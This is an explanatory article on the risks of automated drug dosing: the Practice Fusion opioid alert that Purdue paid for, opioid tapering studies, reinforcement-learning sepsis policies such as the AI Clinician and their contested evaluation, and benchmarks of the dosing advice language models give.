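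Missed doses are especially dangerous with such a drug. In the same trial, only 39% of the patients on lithium took it reliably. Suppose a patient takes half the prescribed tablets and has a level of 0.4, and software doubles the dose to bring the level into range. If the patient is then admitted to a ward where nurses give out every tablet, the level will rise to 1.6, which is toxic and twice the top of the target range.

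## Opioids: doses driven by pain scores and by a sponsored alert

A dosing process can do harm even when every reading is accurate and everyone follows the rules, if its designers chose the wrong goal. Two cases involve opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone. Opioids also make patients drowsy and slow their breathing, and a large enough dose can stop it. In the first case, a hospital set doses to lower pain scores, and in the second, a software company designed its advice to increase sales.

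### Treating the number

The pain score is the patient's own rating, from 0 for no pain to 10 for the worst imaginable. An article from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) traces its influence on dosing to the 1980s, when doctors learned to respond to the stated level of pain and bring high scores down. The KevinMD commentary *It's time to replace the 0 to 10 pain intensity scale* (2023) adds that doctors treating cancer and dying patients combined the score with "titrate to effect", the principle of raising the dose until the pain eases. According to the commentary, serious distortion began only when doctors extended this approach to outpatients with chronic pain from other causes.

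Many patients were in pain that nobody treated, so hospitals had good reason to take pain scores seriously. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued pain guidelines meant to correct this undertreatment. Hanks (2008) argues in *The Law of Unintended Consequences* that the resulting focus on pain scores inadvertently led to serious adverse drug events.

Vila and colleagues (2005) compared the periods before and after a hospital adopted a numerical algorithm, a fixed rule that based pain treatment on the patient's pain score. Patients became more satisfied with their pain control, but oversedation reactions to opioids also became more frequent per patient-day in the hospital. Most of the affected patients had become less alert before the reaction.

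That last finding matters most for anyone designing a dosing rule, because a warning sign was available and the rule did not use it. Suppose a patient reports a pain score of 8 and receives a dose. An hour later she reports a 7, but she keeps dozing off while the nurse is talking to her. A rule based on the score alone calls for more opioid. A rule that also includes sedation can withhold the next dose and alert a doctor, who may try a different kind of painkiller. Her pain still needs treatment, but giving her more of the same drug is no longer safe.

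Hospitals already have tools for measuring sedation from opioids. Banner Health's *Pain Management*, a US hospital policy, includes the Pasero Opioid-Induced Sedation Scale, on which a nurse rates how drowsy a patient is. *Safety and preliminary outcomes of short-acting opioid agonist treatment (sOAT)*, a small study of hospitalized patients with opioid addiction, describes a patient who scored 3, a level at which people drift off in mid-conversation. Staff withheld the patient's scheduled hydromorphone, a strong opioid. Twelve hours later they found a used syringe in the bed, and the patient admitted taking opioids that nobody had prescribed. The sedation score reflected the effect of those drugs, which software that calculated the next dose from the hospital's medication record would have missed.

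A sedation check only works if staff do it often enough, and before each dose. The before-and-after comparison by Vila and colleagues doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the extra reactions at the hospital they studied, because it can't separate the algorithm's effect from other changes at the same time, such as sicker patients, different drugs or better reporting. If staff had reported half of all oversedation reactions before the change and all of them afterward, the recorded rate would have doubled without any additional harm. A comparison with similar hospitals that did not adopt the algorithm would have helped. Still, opioids cause sedation, and dosing to lower pain scores without regard to sedation could be expected to cause more of it.

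### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. The company said about 30,000 practices used it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Drug makers paid the company to create alerts that appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient. These alerts are clinical decision support, so the doctor still decides what to prescribe.

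The fullest account of the opioid alert is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in an agreement that deferred its prosecution. It does not name the drug company, but the department's *Information*, which sets out criminal charges, identifies the company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release opioids. The label for Purdue's leading product reserved the drug for severe pain that other treatments could not control.

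When Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013, they considered screening patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but dropped the idea. In March 2015, a Practice Fusion employee wrote to colleagues that the average dose of OxyContin was falling because doctors had become hesitant about high doses, and that Purdue was considering pain assessments at every visit. Practice Fusion then estimated that an alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, split equally among the marketing budgets of its three extended-release brands.

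The program went live in July 2016 and had three parts:

1. The first alert encouraged the doctor to record a pain score.
2. If a patient had two or more scores of at least 4 within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second alert suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If a patient had scored 4 or higher twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, a third alert called for a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

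Nothing in this sequence ordered a drug or set a dose. The menu had nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, referral to a specialist, and one entry for opioids that mentioned extended-release opioids in parentheses. The menu was biased because it presented these options as equals. A pain score of 4 is well below severe pain, which Banner Health's policy generally defines as 8 to 10, and the alert offered extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid.

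Both companies knew this conflicted with medical advice. Two weeks after their contract took effect, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline advising doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain, start opioids in immediate-release form and use the lowest effective dose. Staff working on the alert read the guideline but left out its recommendations.

By the end of November 2016, the alerts had been shown to 97,000 clinicians during 21 million visits. They continued until spring 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times in all. Clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, and the Department of Justice concluded that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. That estimate is probably rough, because doctors with more patients in pain would see more alerts and would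 also prescribe more opioids even without the alerts.

### What the two companies measured

Purdue's planning documents listed "Increase in ERO prescribing" (ERO means extended-release opioid) as the program's performance indicator. The alert collected pain scores, but the indicator did not measure patients' pain.

Practice Fusion analyzed those scores and presented the results at Purdue's headquarters in December 2016. Pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share for any treatment in the comparison. Confounding by indication may explain this, if doctors gave the drugs to the patients with the most stubborn pain. But the result gave the companies a reason to stop and investigate. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program, mainly because it had not had a proper legal review, but the program continued.

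The companies' public results gave a different impression. In a poster, they reported that the share of treatment plans listing opioid therapy fell from 33.1% to 20.2% while the alert was running. A reader could easily have concluded that the program was reducing opioid use. However, the poster covered what doctors wrote in treatment plans, not prescriptions, and gave no separate figure for extended-release opioids. It also did not mention that Purdue's marketing budgets had paid for the alert.

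In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Just over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds for the opioid scheme, which the company admitted. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts and about false statements made to get the software certified. The company did not admit those allegations.

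The agreement also required an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before it went live. Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion denied the organization adequate access to information and failed to replace it after it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid a $200,000 fine in March 2022 and accepted an eleven-week extension, according to *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont.

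### Why a clinician's approval did not prevent the harm

The hospital's staff wanted patients to be comfortable and safe, but they measured only comfort. When patients became oversedated, the hospital had good reason to measure safety too. A seller that wanted higher sales shaped the target of the Practice Fusion alert, so more data would not have fixed the problem. In June 2016 a Purdue physician who was uneasy about the program's commercial aims got the planned analysis changed so that it no longer focused on the rise in Purdue prescriptions, but the alerts stayed the same. A dosing program with a target shaped by a seller needs outside reviewers who can see who paid for it and what the payer expects in return.

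The two cases overlap because the sponsored alert relied on the same 0-to-10 pain score that hospitals had adopted in good faith. Doctors who had been told for years that they must respond to high scores would have found nothing odd about an alert prompting them to do so.

Clinicians had authority over the prescriptions in both cases. In the hospital, they could check an order against the pain score and find it correct, because the order and the check were based on the same incomplete information. Clinicians who review orders for approval can more easily spot a departure from a rule than a fault in the rule.

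In the Practice Fusion case, physicians at both companies had approved the alert before it went live. One was Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing extended-release opioids. The doctors who then saw the alert did not know that a marketing department had helped write it, and they could not have noticed its effect from their own patients. Even if the alert caused 100,000 extra prescriptions, that would be fewer than one for every 2,000 alerts, and each might have looked reasonable on its own. Only someone comparing prescribing across thousands of practices could have seen the shift, and the companies that had those figures were profiting from it.

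### When the target was a lower dose

After the CDC's 2016 guideline, the pressure was to lower opioid doses rather than raise them. The guideline recommended tapering, a gradual reduction, when the harms of treatment outweighed the benefits for a particular patient. Some health systems and US states went further and imposed dose limits with few exceptions. A limit like this is easy to automate, and its risks can be overlooked because it never raises a dose. Patients who have taken opioids for years depend on them physically, so a cut can bring withdrawal, worse pain and despair, and some people turn to illegal opioids. They also lose tolerance, so they can overdose on an amount they used to take every day.

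Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022) conducted one of the stronger studies of these cuts, *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*. They used insurance records to imitate a randomized trial, covering 415,123 periods of stable treatment in 199,836 people, all taking the equivalent of at least 50 mg of morphine a day. They excluded patients with signs of opioid misuse because those patients are already at higher risk and doctors are more likely to cut their doses.

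A simple comparison can make tapering look too safe, because someone who overdoses in the first month cannot start a taper in the second. Larochelle and colleagues therefore made three copies of each patient's record and assigned one each to tapering, abrupt stopping and a stable dose. They removed a copy once the patient's actual dose no longer matched its assigned strategy, and weighted the remaining copies to make up for the removed ones.

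Over about eleven months, 1.10% of patients in the tapering group had an overdose or a suicidal crisis (suicidal thoughts or an attempt), compared with 0.96% of those on a stable dose. The estimated difference was 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.26), or roughly one extra event for every 670 patients. The estimate for abrupt stopping was higher, at 1.28%, but too uncertain to distinguish from the stable-dose estimate.

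The average difference is small, but it varied by dose. Tapering was not associated with any increase among patients taking 50 to 89 mg a day, but among those taking 200 mg or more the difference was 0.39 percentage points, or about one extra event for every 260 patients. A dose limit forces the largest cuts on this higher-dose group. Larochelle and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support mandatory tapers or dose thresholds for all patients on long-term opioids.

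Insurance records do not show whether a patient agreed to a taper, so this study does not isolate the effect of forced tapers. The closest thing to a test of involuntary stopping comes from patients whose doctor retired, died or otherwise left practice, because the doctor's departure has little to do with any one patient's health. Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?* describes a comparison of 48,079 such Medicare patients with the same number whose doctor stayed. Losing the doctor led to more mental health crises, including suicide attempts, and more hospital visits for several months. It did not significantly change the rate of overdose or death.

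Earlier work had suggested much greater harm. Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis*, followed 113,618 patients and estimated 7.6 mental health crises per 100 person-years after tapering, against 3.3 without it. The overdose rates were 9.3 and 5.5, but these included hospital visits for withdrawal, which tapering can cause directly. Patients who tapered had also had more overdoses and depression beforehand. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for this, though probably not completely. The smaller figures from Larochelle and colleagues seem more accurate for patients without signs of misuse.

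Reducing a high dose early may help prevent overdoses. In *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, people who had recently reached high long-term doses and started a taper within three months had fewer overdoses over the following year, though the study showed only an association. The CDC (2022) cites research in which stopping opioids was riskier for patients who had taken them longer. A dose limit that applied equally to patients in their fourth month and their tenth year of treatment would ignore that difference in risk.

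Yang, Prajapati and colleagues (2025) show in *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality* that a rule for lowering doses can also have the wrong target. They studied Medicare patients aged 65 and over on long-term opioids. The table gives the odds of each outcome relative to those for patients on a steady dose, which are set at 1.

| Monthly change in dose | Overdose | Opioid addiction | Death from any cause |
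|---|---|---|---|
| Increase of more than 10% | 2.08 | 1.60 | 1.51 |
| Cut of 10% to 40% | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Cut of more than 40% | 0.74 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The values for the slower cuts do not differ significantly from 1, although the risk of death did rise significantly in some additional analyses. Some of the deaths after increases and rapid cuts may reflect confounding, because serious illness can both change a patient's dose and cause death. If a health system judged its software by overdoses and new cases of addiction, the outcomes opioid policy most often aims to reduce, rapid cuts would score best in the table. The software would then learn to make them, even though patients whose doses were cut rapidly were more likely to die than those whose doses stayed the same.

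## Sepsis: a dosing policy learned from hospital records

Survival is a better target for dosing software than a pain score or a sales figure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a program built with survival as its target. It learned how to dose two treatments from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. The program had not dosed any patients, so the researchers had to estimate the effect of its doses from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Much of the dispute about the AI Clinician concerns that estimate.

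Blood pressure often falls when an infection leads to sepsis, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mm Hg, give fluid until it stops helping, then add a vasopressor. Patients who need the vasopressor because fluid alone cannot maintain their pressure have septic shock, and over 40% of them die in hospital. Too much fluid can damage the kidneys, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so similar patients get different doses, and a program can learn from that variation.

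### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest total reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician from the records in six steps.

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.
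2. A clustering algorithm, which puts similar data together, sorted the steps into 750 groups. Each group is a "state", and the program treats all patients in the same state as alike.
3. They divided the fluid given in each step into five levels, one for no fluid and four for increasing amounts. They did the same for the highest vasopressor dose, which made 25 possible combinations.
4. For each state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. They left out moves that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program would not recommend treatments doctors had hardly ever tried.
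5. They set a reward of +100 for a patient who survived 90 days and -100 for one who died, with nothing in between.
6. The program then calculated which combination had the highest value in each state.

The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward that a patient in that state can expect if the policy makes every later decision:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

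Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under the policy, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the patient then moves to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose every patient in some state either recovers or dies in the next step, and that 80% survive on a low vasopressor dose and 85% on a high one. The low dose is worth 0.80 × 100 - 0.20 × 100 = 60 points and the high dose 70, so the program picks the high dose. An earlier state that always leads to this one is worth 0.99 × 70, or 69.3. By working backward like this, the program can take into account a death or recovery that comes days after a decision. It started from a random policy, calculated the value of every state, switched to the best action in each, and repeated the last two steps until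 no switch raised a state's value.

The final policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Patients there had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would have done from patients treated under a different one. The usual method, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Each patient's weight is

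$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the treatment the patient received at step $t$. If the new policy would never have given that treatment, the fraction is zero, and so is the weight for the patient's whole stay.

Because the probabilities multiply, the number of patients whose treatment matches the policy falls quickly with each step. If doctors choose the recommended combination half the time, the chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy through ten steps is 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 17 patients in 17,000 match. One more death among those 17 would raise the estimated death rate by about 6 percentage points. Komorowski and colleagues set aside only a fifth of the Boston patients for testing, which in this example would leave about three matches.

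A match rate of one half is probably too high. In the 128 hospitals, the fluid dose was close to the recommended one only about 36% of the time, so both doses can't have been close more often than that. At 36%, fewer than one patient in 17,000 would match for ten steps.

To avoid this problem, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened version of the policy, which assigned a 99% probability to the recommended combination and 1% to something else, so no patient's weight was exactly zero. But in the example above, a single departure from the recommendation still cuts a patient's weight to about a hundredth, and the 17 full matches would carry about 90% of the total weight.

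On the records from the 128 hospitals, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough way to convert such values into death rates. For stays of about 14 steps, the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in those hospitals. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor are very unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten deaths from sepsis, so the policy's estimated value is probably much too high.

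Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's five creators, counted the patients whose treatment matched a similar policy learned from the same database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had any weight in the evaluation. Those patients were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

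The AI Clinician's other main result was that patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses are smaller than these, so patients whose doses were far from the recommendation had usually received a lot of treatment because they were very ill. The pattern is therefore almost no evidence that the recommended doses are good.

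### The dispute over dangerous recommendations

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed in the original results that a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski and colleagues had built. Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation favored patients who needed little treatment, and that a policy could avoid being penalized for difficult cases by treating them differently than the doctors did.

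In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-treatment policy scored well because the method judged it only on the healthiest patients. They said the AI Clinician did not have this advantage because it often recommended vasopressors. This explains the odd result but also confirms that a policy's score depends heavily on which patients' treatment matched it.

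Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps, because vasopressors act almost immediately. A patient's blood pressure could collapse and return to normal on a vasopressor within one step. The record could then show a normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, and the program might learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a first compromise with the available data.

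To see what such a policy would recommend, Jeter and colleagues built their own version, using one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and a vasopressor. They described one patient whose blood pressure was below 65 mm Hg for much of a 15-hour period while the program recommended neither treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was a single case from a different model. They added that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so the case was probably unusual.

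If the doctors had a reason, the database did not contain it, and a program trained on such records could learn the wrong lesson. The same confounding by indication made antidepressants appear to delay recovery, but here it can occur at every step. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warn that an evaluation must include everything the doctors used to make their decisions. No statistical test can establish that it does. In earlier work, Gottesman and colleagues had seen learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program rated minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, above treatments with known bad results.

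Leaving out rare treatments should reduce this danger, and Komorowski and colleagues cited this as a safeguard. But in 237 of the 750 states, almost a third, doctors had chosen the recommended combination 5% of the time or less.

The recommendations also depend on technical choices that have no medical meaning. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that the length of the time step, the reward, the input variables and the random starting point could each change a learned sepsis policy significantly.

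Komorowski and colleagues never proposed using this version on patients. They described it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly and said it needed prospective testing, on patients treated from then on. They also defended using 90-day survival as the reward, while Jeter and colleagues thought the program should be rewarded for maintaining blood pressure. Trials had shown that treatment can improve blood pressure or urine output and still make long-term survival worse. The disadvantage of using survival is that the program gets only one result for all the decisions in a patient's stay. Programs that learn insulin doses have an easier task, because they can use each new glucose reading as feedback.

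### Sudden changes in dose

A dose that is reasonable on its own can be dangerous if it differs too much from the previous one. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp increase can cause very high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Doctors normally change the dose gradually.

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) looked for sudden dose changes in the recommendations of a related policy, which used a neural network instead of 750 fixed states. They counted patients whose vasopressor dose jumped by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next. Even a steady dose above 0.5 is usually considered high. Doctors had made such a jump for 3% of the 2,160 test patients, while the learned policy recommended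 it for 35%.

Jia and colleagues then gave the program the most recent change in dose as an extra input and penalized large jumps during training. The share of patients with a large jump fell to 8%. They judged this close enough to normal practice, though it was still nearly three times the doctors' rate. The original reward covered only survival and signs of organ damage, so training did not penalize large jumps until someone checked for them.

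### Teaching the policy to avoid unsafe doses

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied a similar approach to the AI Clinician itself. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were on the team. They used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that are likely to be dangerous, then counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 data points from the Boston records. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

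| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it in this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure (below 55 mm Hg) | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure (above 95) | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal or high blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 liters of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37% |

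The original AI Clinician recommended three of these decisions less often than doctors made them. For withholding fluid from patients with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, the difference was not statistically significant. This partly answers Jeter and colleagues, whose example was a patient with low blood pressure who was left untreated. The AI Clinician sometimes recommended leaving such patients untreated, but less often than doctors did so.

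Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, an amount they found by trial and error. Doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2% of the data points). The original policy recommended 20,079, and the retrained policy recommended 18,929 (1.9%), 12% fewer than the doctors made. Most of the unsafe recommendations remained after retraining. The program will still recommend an unsafe decision if the expected gain in survival outweighs the penalty.

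Some of these decisions may have been right for the patient. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in people with less organ failure, perhaps because those patients were coping well. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. Banning these decisions could therefore harm some patients. The four definitions also do not cover sudden changes in dose, so the retrained policy could score well on this test and still recommend dangerous jumps.

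After retraining, the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues concluded that making the policy safer had reduced its performance only slightly. These estimates are hard to believe. If the scale still ran from -100 for death to 100 for survival, they would mean that almost every patient survived under the original policy and half died under the doctors. But in the 2018 study, 19% of the Boston patients died within 90 days. The count of unsafe decisions is more trustworthy because it is made by checking recommendations against a written definition, without guessing what would have happened to the patients.

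### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to a much smaller task. For patients with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine, the program decided every hour only whether to start a second vasopressor, vasopressin. It did not choose a dose or decide when to stop. The reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.

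The program learned its rule from the records of 3,608 patients in California, and Kalimouttou and colleagues tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. Current guidelines suggest starting at about 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

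When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of death were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for many measures of how ill the patients were. They also tested whether agreement with the rule predicted deaths in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, which it should not, and found no significant link.

The result is still fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. An unrecorded variable could explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46 each. The records did not show where the infection was or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much.

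Randomized trials also give reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, cites a pooled estimate in which vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by about 5%, with an interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. The benefit in the JAMA study was larger than the trials suggest, but the two figures measure different things, and good timing might make vasopressin more effective than it was in the trials. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the JAMA study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

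### Testing on patients

All the results for the AI Clinician, its safer versions and the vasopressin rule come from records, and no patient in these studies received a treatment because a program had recommended it. Researchers have tested how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's advice, for example in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, but they used patient scenarios. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found that most evidence on using AI to tailor fluid treatment was still retrospective, and concluded that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence. The vasopressin researchers plan to try their rule in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

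A randomized trial can test part of the vasopressin rule's recommendation without using the program. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes such a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. In some periods, a hospital's doctors are advised to start vasopressin once the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. In other periods the threshold is 0.4, close to the median dose at which doctors in the JAMA study started it. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

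Fewer deaths under the lower threshold would support starting vasopressin earlier, but would not show that a learned rule is better than a fixed threshold that a nurse can remember. To test that, researchers would have to assign some patients to the learned rule and others to a low fixed threshold.

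## Language models: tests of their dosing advice

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, tested whether language models could apply dosing rules short enough to fit on a packet to questions from the public. For example, an adult taking Extra Strength Tylenol may take two 500 mg caplets every six hours, but no more than six in 24 hours. Their test, DoseBench, covers ibuprofen and acetaminophen (the painkiller in Tylenol, known in many countries as paracetamol).

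### Another dose of a painkiller

DoseBench contains 230 questions, including 145 from the discussion site Reddit. The correct answer is "yes" for 74, "no" for 114 and "ambiguous" for 42. Ambiguous questions usually leave out a fact that could change the answer. For example, one person asked about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg had not worked well enough, but did not mention when they took the first dose. Two people labeled all the questions independently and agreed on 222.

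Eight models answered each question five times, and Kousar and colleagues took the most common answer as final. The table shows five of the models. A false approval is a "yes" to a dose that the rules prohibit.

| Model | Correct answers | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
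| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

Always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%, so even the best result is poor. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model's errors are. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. It once approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. Its explanation was that 4,000 mg is within the usual daily maximum, which ignores the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. It rated its confidence 9 out of 10, the same as when it correctly rejected a dose of 1,500 mg.

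GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, called prohibited doses ambiguous more often than it approved them. Of the 114 prohibited doses, it approved 17, correctly rejected 55 and called most of the others ambiguous. It also approved only about half of the permitted doses. Wrongly calling a dose ambiguous may mean someone has to call a pharmacist, whereas a false approval can lead to an overdose, so accuracy alone understates this model's safety.

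These scores probably understate what current models can do. Kousar and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in both GPT-5 models and asked for explanations of only one or two sentences, which makes it harder to answer questions that involve adding up several doses. The other six models are older, and companies have since released stronger ones. Not every false approval is dangerous, because the test checks doses against the label and some labels set a daily limit well below the general maximum of 4,000 mg.

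### Prescription review against pharmacists

Models look much better in *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025), which compares them with pharmacists at finding prescription errors. The test, RxBench, covers 14 types of error, including wrong doses, interactions and drugs unsuitable for a patient's kidneys. Twenty-seven pharmacists from three hospitals took a 100-question version without reference books, and 18 models released between November 2024 and May 2025 answered the same questions.

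On the 51 questions with a single correct option, Grok-4 scored 94.1% and the most senior pharmacists 90.2%, a difference of about two questions. On ten questions with several correct options, Qwen3-235B got eight completely right, while the pharmacists averaged about two. The remaining 39 questions were closer to real work, because they presented a patient and a prescription and asked for a written review. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on these, 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the three grades of pharmacist. A review scored zero if it named the wrong type of error, and part of the credit was for resembling the reference answer.

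The models clearly did well on the textbook material, but this is weak evidence that they would outperform a pharmacist at work. Pharmacists normally look up doses, and the questions came from training textbooks that may have been in the models' training data. The best model scored less than half the marks for written reviews. In October 2025, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where physicians outperformed ChatGPT in real-world advice on drug treatment. Exam material remains common in newer tests. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) compared five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a pharmacists' skills competition.

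### When the patient leaves something out

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues against autonomous use, mainly on the grounds that patients, unlike exam questions, often do not supply every fact needed for the answer. The article reviews other people's research and concerns triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) rather than dosing. Eight of its 13 authors, including the first, list the company Atman Labs as an affiliation. The article declares no conflict of interest and does not describe the company's business.

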